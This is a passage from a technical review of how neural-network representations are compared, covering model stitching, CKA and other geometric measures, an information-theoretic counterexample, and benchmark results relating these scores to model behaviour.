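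*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much the stitcher learns by itself. It also shows that kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA, can bound the error after stitching. Such a bound must also account for the receiver's upper layers. Networks A and C have a CKA of 0.99995, but if the task is to report the second toss, no stitcher can make C's activations useful to A's upper layers.

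### Stitching in both directions

Successful stitching in one direction does not establish functional similarity. Within a single network, a later layer's activations are a function of an earlier layer's, so a stitcher that copies the layers between them can always replace the later layer with the earlier one. Stitching in the other direction fails if the layers between them discard something the task requires.

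Almudévar and Ortega therefore train a stitcher in each direction. For each, they divide the hybrid's accuracy by the receiver's original accuracy, and they take the lower ratio as the similarity. If one direction gives 0.98 and the other 0.60, the similarity is 0.60.

They tested this on the image classifiers they had used for the reconstruction score. The difference between the two directions was most often near zero, which they attribute to pairs of adjacent layers, but many pairs had large differences. These large differences support their advice to test both directions, but are weaker evidence that a failure in one direction always meant missing information, because their stitchers were linear and could not undo a nonlinear layer, even one that kept all the information.

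### Equal loss without the same information

Almudévar and Ortega also claim that perfect stitching in both directions is equivalent to functional similarity as they define it. They assume that each network's upper layers, or head, make the best possible predictions from its own representation, and that the stitcher can be any function. Under these assumptions, functional similarity implies perfect stitching in both directions, but the converse is false.

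Suppose the label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Code Z₁ copies the label but is wrong 10% of the time. Code Z₂ does the same, with independent errors. The best head for either code gives the label it reads a probability of 0.9, so its average loss is

H(Y|Z₁) = H(Y|Z₂) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

If we feed Z₁ into the head trained on Z₂ without retraining the head, it is still right 90% of the time and its loss is still 0.469 bits. The same is true if we feed Z₂ into the head trained on Z₁, so stitching doesn't reduce accuracy or increase loss in either direction.

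Now give an observer both codes. They agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. When they agree, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01/0.82, or 1.2%, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.095 bits. When they disagree, either label is equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. The average is

H(Y|Z₁,Z₂) = 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits

Each code therefore adds 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.211 bits about the label to the other, although functional similarity requires it to add nothing.

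The same thing happens when the codes aren't random, as with two ordinary classifiers that each mislabel 10% of a set of photographs and whose errors are independent within each class. With both classifiers, the observer is still 90% accurate, because the observer must guess when they disagree, but now knows which photographs are doubtful.

The error in the proof is in its last step. Perfect stitching of Z₁ into the head for Z₂ does imply that H(Y|Z₁) ≤ H(Y|Z₂). The proof concludes from this that Z₂ adds nothing to Z₁. But the information that Z₂ adds is

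I(Y;Z₂|Z₁) = H(Y|Z₁) − H(Y|Z₁,Z₂)

This is zero only if Z₁ alone leaves as little uncertainty as the two codes together. Comparing the uncertainty each code leaves on its own cannot establish that, because two codes can leave equal uncertainty while carrying different information.

The claim does hold in some important cases. Z₂ can add at most H(Y|Z₁) bits of information about the label, so if an optimal head for Z₁ has a loss of 0.05 bits, Z₂ can add at most 0.05 bits. The claim also holds for two layers of one deterministic network, because the later layer cannot add any information to the earlier one. If both layers leave equal uncertainty about the label, the later layer has kept all the information about it that the earlier layer had.

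A better test for separately trained networks with a substantial error rate is to train a head on both representations together. If this head's loss is well below that of the best head trained on either representation alone, the representations carry different information about the task.

Almudévar and Ortega have a second result that links stitching to usable information, and it avoids this error by restricting the observer. Their predictive family contains only the receiver's head, reading Z₂, and the same head reading Z₁ through a stitcher. For this family,

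I_V(Z₂ → Y|Z₁) = max(0, best loss with a stitcher − original loss)

In this formula, an observer who has both representations must choose one rather than combine them. The result for the two noisy codes is therefore 0 however flexible the stitcher is, although the conditional mutual information is 0.211 bits. The formula correctly describes stitching, which measures whether one representation can replace another, not whether the two carry the same information.

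### From fine tasks to coarse ones

If two representations carry the same information about a detailed task, they also carry the same information about any simpler task whose answer follows from the detailed one. For example, anyone who knows that a tree is an oak also knows that it is a tree. Let Y be the fine label and Y′ = g(Y) the coarse one. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Y;Z₂|Z₁) = I(Y′;Z₂|Z₁) + I(Y;Z₂|Z₁,Y′)

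Neither term on the right can be negative, so if the left side is zero, both terms are zero. This argument uses only the definition of functional similarity, so the mistake about stitching doesn't affect it.

Almudévar and Ortega tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses. They froze the representations of the networks trained on the 100 classes and fitted new linear heads for the superclasses. Functional similarity, measured by the accuracy ratio, was higher on the superclasses, with rare exceptions among the most similar pairs. The researchers attribute these exceptions to noise in training the stitchers. A stitched network that confuses two kinds of tree loses accuracy on the 100 classes but not on the superclasses, because both kinds belong to the same superclass.

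However, perfect stitching on a fine task does not guarantee perfect stitching on a coarse one. Suppose the fine task is to report two coin tosses. One network records the first toss for a random 90% of inputs and the second toss for the rest, and also records which toss it kept. Another network does the same with the percentages reversed. Each leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the pair of tosses, and either network's head can decode the other's representation, so stitching does not increase the loss. If the coarse task is to report only the first toss, the first network's loss is 0.1 bits and the second's is 0.9, and no stitcher can remove the difference. Almudévar and Ortega's proof for stitching assumes that equal average losses on the fine task remain equal on the coarse one, which this example contradicts.

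The most detailed task is to identify the input, and for that task functional similarity is the same as informational equivalence. Two equivalent networks are therefore functionally similar on any task whose answer the input determines. Networks can also be functionally similar on a task without being equivalent. For example, a network that records both tosses and one that records only the first are functionally similar for the first toss.

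The experiments showed a similar pattern when the reconstruction score replaced exact equivalence. As the score approached 1, so did the probability that stitching preserved more than 95% of the original accuracy, but many pairs with low scores also stitched well. A high score below 1 still doesn't guarantee that stitching will work for an arbitrary task, since (10a, b) and 10a score 0.99 although the second code is useless for reporting b. The experiments tested classifiers on the task they had learned, so the features needed for that task probably accounted for much of the variance.

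### Similar dynamics with different geometry

Some networks solve a task with the same basic mechanism but arrange their activations differently. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state from each step to the next. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of weight penalty and 30 random seeds.

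One task was to remember three bits. Each of three input channels occasionally delivered a +1 or −1, and the network had to keep outputting the last value from each. A representative network stored the eight possible memories as stable fixed points (states that stay the same until new input arrives) near the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points lay between them, and from these the state moves towards one of the stable ones.

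The team compared the networks without using distances by drawing a graph of each one. They made each graph by starting the network 100 times near every fixed point and recording which fixed point it moved to. The graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions. But SVCCA scores grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings.

The result was less clear in a task that required networks to add up one noisy signal while ignoring another. The arrangement of fixed points still depended on the activation function, and some architectures spread the running total over many more dimensions than others. The graph comparison requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the team left out networks with a different number, which made up less than 10% of the networks on the memory task.

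Geometric scores had a more serious problem on the same task. In one comparison, a trained network with tanh activations was more similar by SVCCA to two untrained networks than to a trained network with ReLUs, even though only the trained networks could do the task. The geometry reflected the activation function more than what the networks had learned.

### Linear networks with identical outputs

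Braun and colleagues proved that linear networks with the same outputs can have almost any hidden geometry. A network with one hidden layer computes W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. To test common measures, the researchers moved networks at random through the set of weights that solve a task exactly. When neither the weights nor the activations were constrained in size, RSA scores between networks rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the networks had the same function. A linear decoder fitted to the starting activations soon failed, although the network's own output stayed the same.

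RSA scores were stable between networks that solved the task with the smallest possible weights, and between networks that minimised the combined size of their hidden activations and output weights. But the two kinds of solution generally have different kernel matrices, so RSA scores between them were imperfect even when the networks computed the same function.

Linear regression was also misleading because how well one network's hidden activations predicted another's depended mainly on which kinds of solution the researchers compared, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. Unconstrained networks also encode parts of the input that the task doesn't need, so their activations predict those of constrained networks well, but the constrained networks' activations cannot predict theirs.

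Stitching would treat all these networks as alike. If two linear networks have the same outputs, a linear stitcher can compute the output from one network's hidden layer and then find hidden activations in the other that produce it. The penalty is therefore zero in both directions, whatever the geometry. This correctly shows that the representations support the same task, but the stitcher itself computes the output from the first network's hidden layer, as it can at the last hidden layer of any classifier.

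CKA can also be 1 when two networks give opposite answers. Reversing the sign of W₂ reverses every output but leaves the hidden layer unchanged, so CKA between the hidden layers of the original and modified networks is 1. Stitching is also perfect, because the hidden layers support the same tasks.

### Which scores track behaviour

These examples show that geometric and functional similarity can differ, but not how often they do in trained networks. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 sets of images, including silhouettes, stylised pictures, faces and flowers. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations, usually from the layer before the output. They then measured how similarly each pair of models behaved, for example whether both models failed on the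 same images or confused the same classes. The table gives the average correlation between each geometric measure and behavioural similarity across pairs of models.

| Measure | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

This is good evidence that overall geometry often reflects behaviour, and that the more flexible measures can miss differences in function. Regression did poorly partly because the activations of trained networks can be used to predict those of untrained ones.

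However, the 19 models included untrained versions of four architectures. Procrustes distance, CKA and RSA were also the best at separating trained models from untrained ones, so much of their correlation with behaviour may come from this easy distinction. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they compared mostly coarse differences, and that reading out behaviour differently might change the results.

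The *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) includes a harder test, which uses groups of ten networks trained identically except for their random seeds, giving 45 pairs per group. It checks whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy, or in their predictions for individual inputs. Another test checks whether a measure rates nearby layers of a network as more similar than distant ones. The other three use networks whose training differed in a known way. In one of these, the researchers added artificial clues to the training data that revealed the correct label with varying reliability, then checked whether a measure could group networks by how reliable their clues had been. On this test, CKA scored a perfect 1.00 for a ResNet but only 0.38 for BERT.

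Across all six tests, CKA ranked first of 24 measures for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that suits the kind of model and the question. They also point out that networks with the same behaviour may work differently inside, so a measure that fails a behavioural test may be detecting a real difference.

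Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, reran the benchmark with measures that combine several layers. They rescaled each layer's centred kernel matrix and added a constant so that every entry was at least 0 and every row summed to 1, which turned the entries into the transition probabilities of a random walk between inputs. This step alone does not change CKA. They then multiplied the matrices from several layers, which favours pairs of inputs that are linked in all of them, and computed CKA between the two networks' products.

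The table gives the rank correlations between each measure and differences in behaviour. SmolLM2 is a language model, and VGG is a family of image classifiers. The neighbour measure is the overlap between the sets of nearest neighbours.

| Networks | Difference in | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Neighbours | Multi-layer CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
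| SmolLM2 | Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| BERT | Outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| SmolLM2 | Outputs | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 | Accuracy | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.06 | −0.11 | 0.17 |
| ResNet101 | Accuracy | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| VGG11 | Accuracy | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| VGG19 | Accuracy | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.35 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

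With 45 pairs, a correlation below about 0.3 could easily be due to chance, and the pairs are not independent because each network appears in nine of them. CKA exceeds 0.3 in only four of the eight rows. Its correlation of 0.66 with behaviour in the study by Bo and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that CKA can distinguish networks that differ only in their seeds.

For BERT, differences in outputs were easier to predict than differences in accuracy, perhaps because two networks can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes. The two noisy codes are an extreme case, since they have the same accuracy but give different outputs on 18% of inputs.

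Combining layers helped most with language models. The highest correlation in these tests, 0.74, came from a multi-layer version of distance correlation, a relative of CKA that compares distances instead of dot products. Multi-layer CKA also reached 0.41 and 0.20 on the antonym and numerical tests in the benchmark by Ding's group, compared with 0.23 and 0.12 for CKA. But layers from throughout the network worked best for accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for outputs, so some of the gain may come from choosing layers to suit the test. The results for graph networks were mixed, and Khandait and Gerken acknowledge that their measures, like earlier ones, do not perform well in every case.
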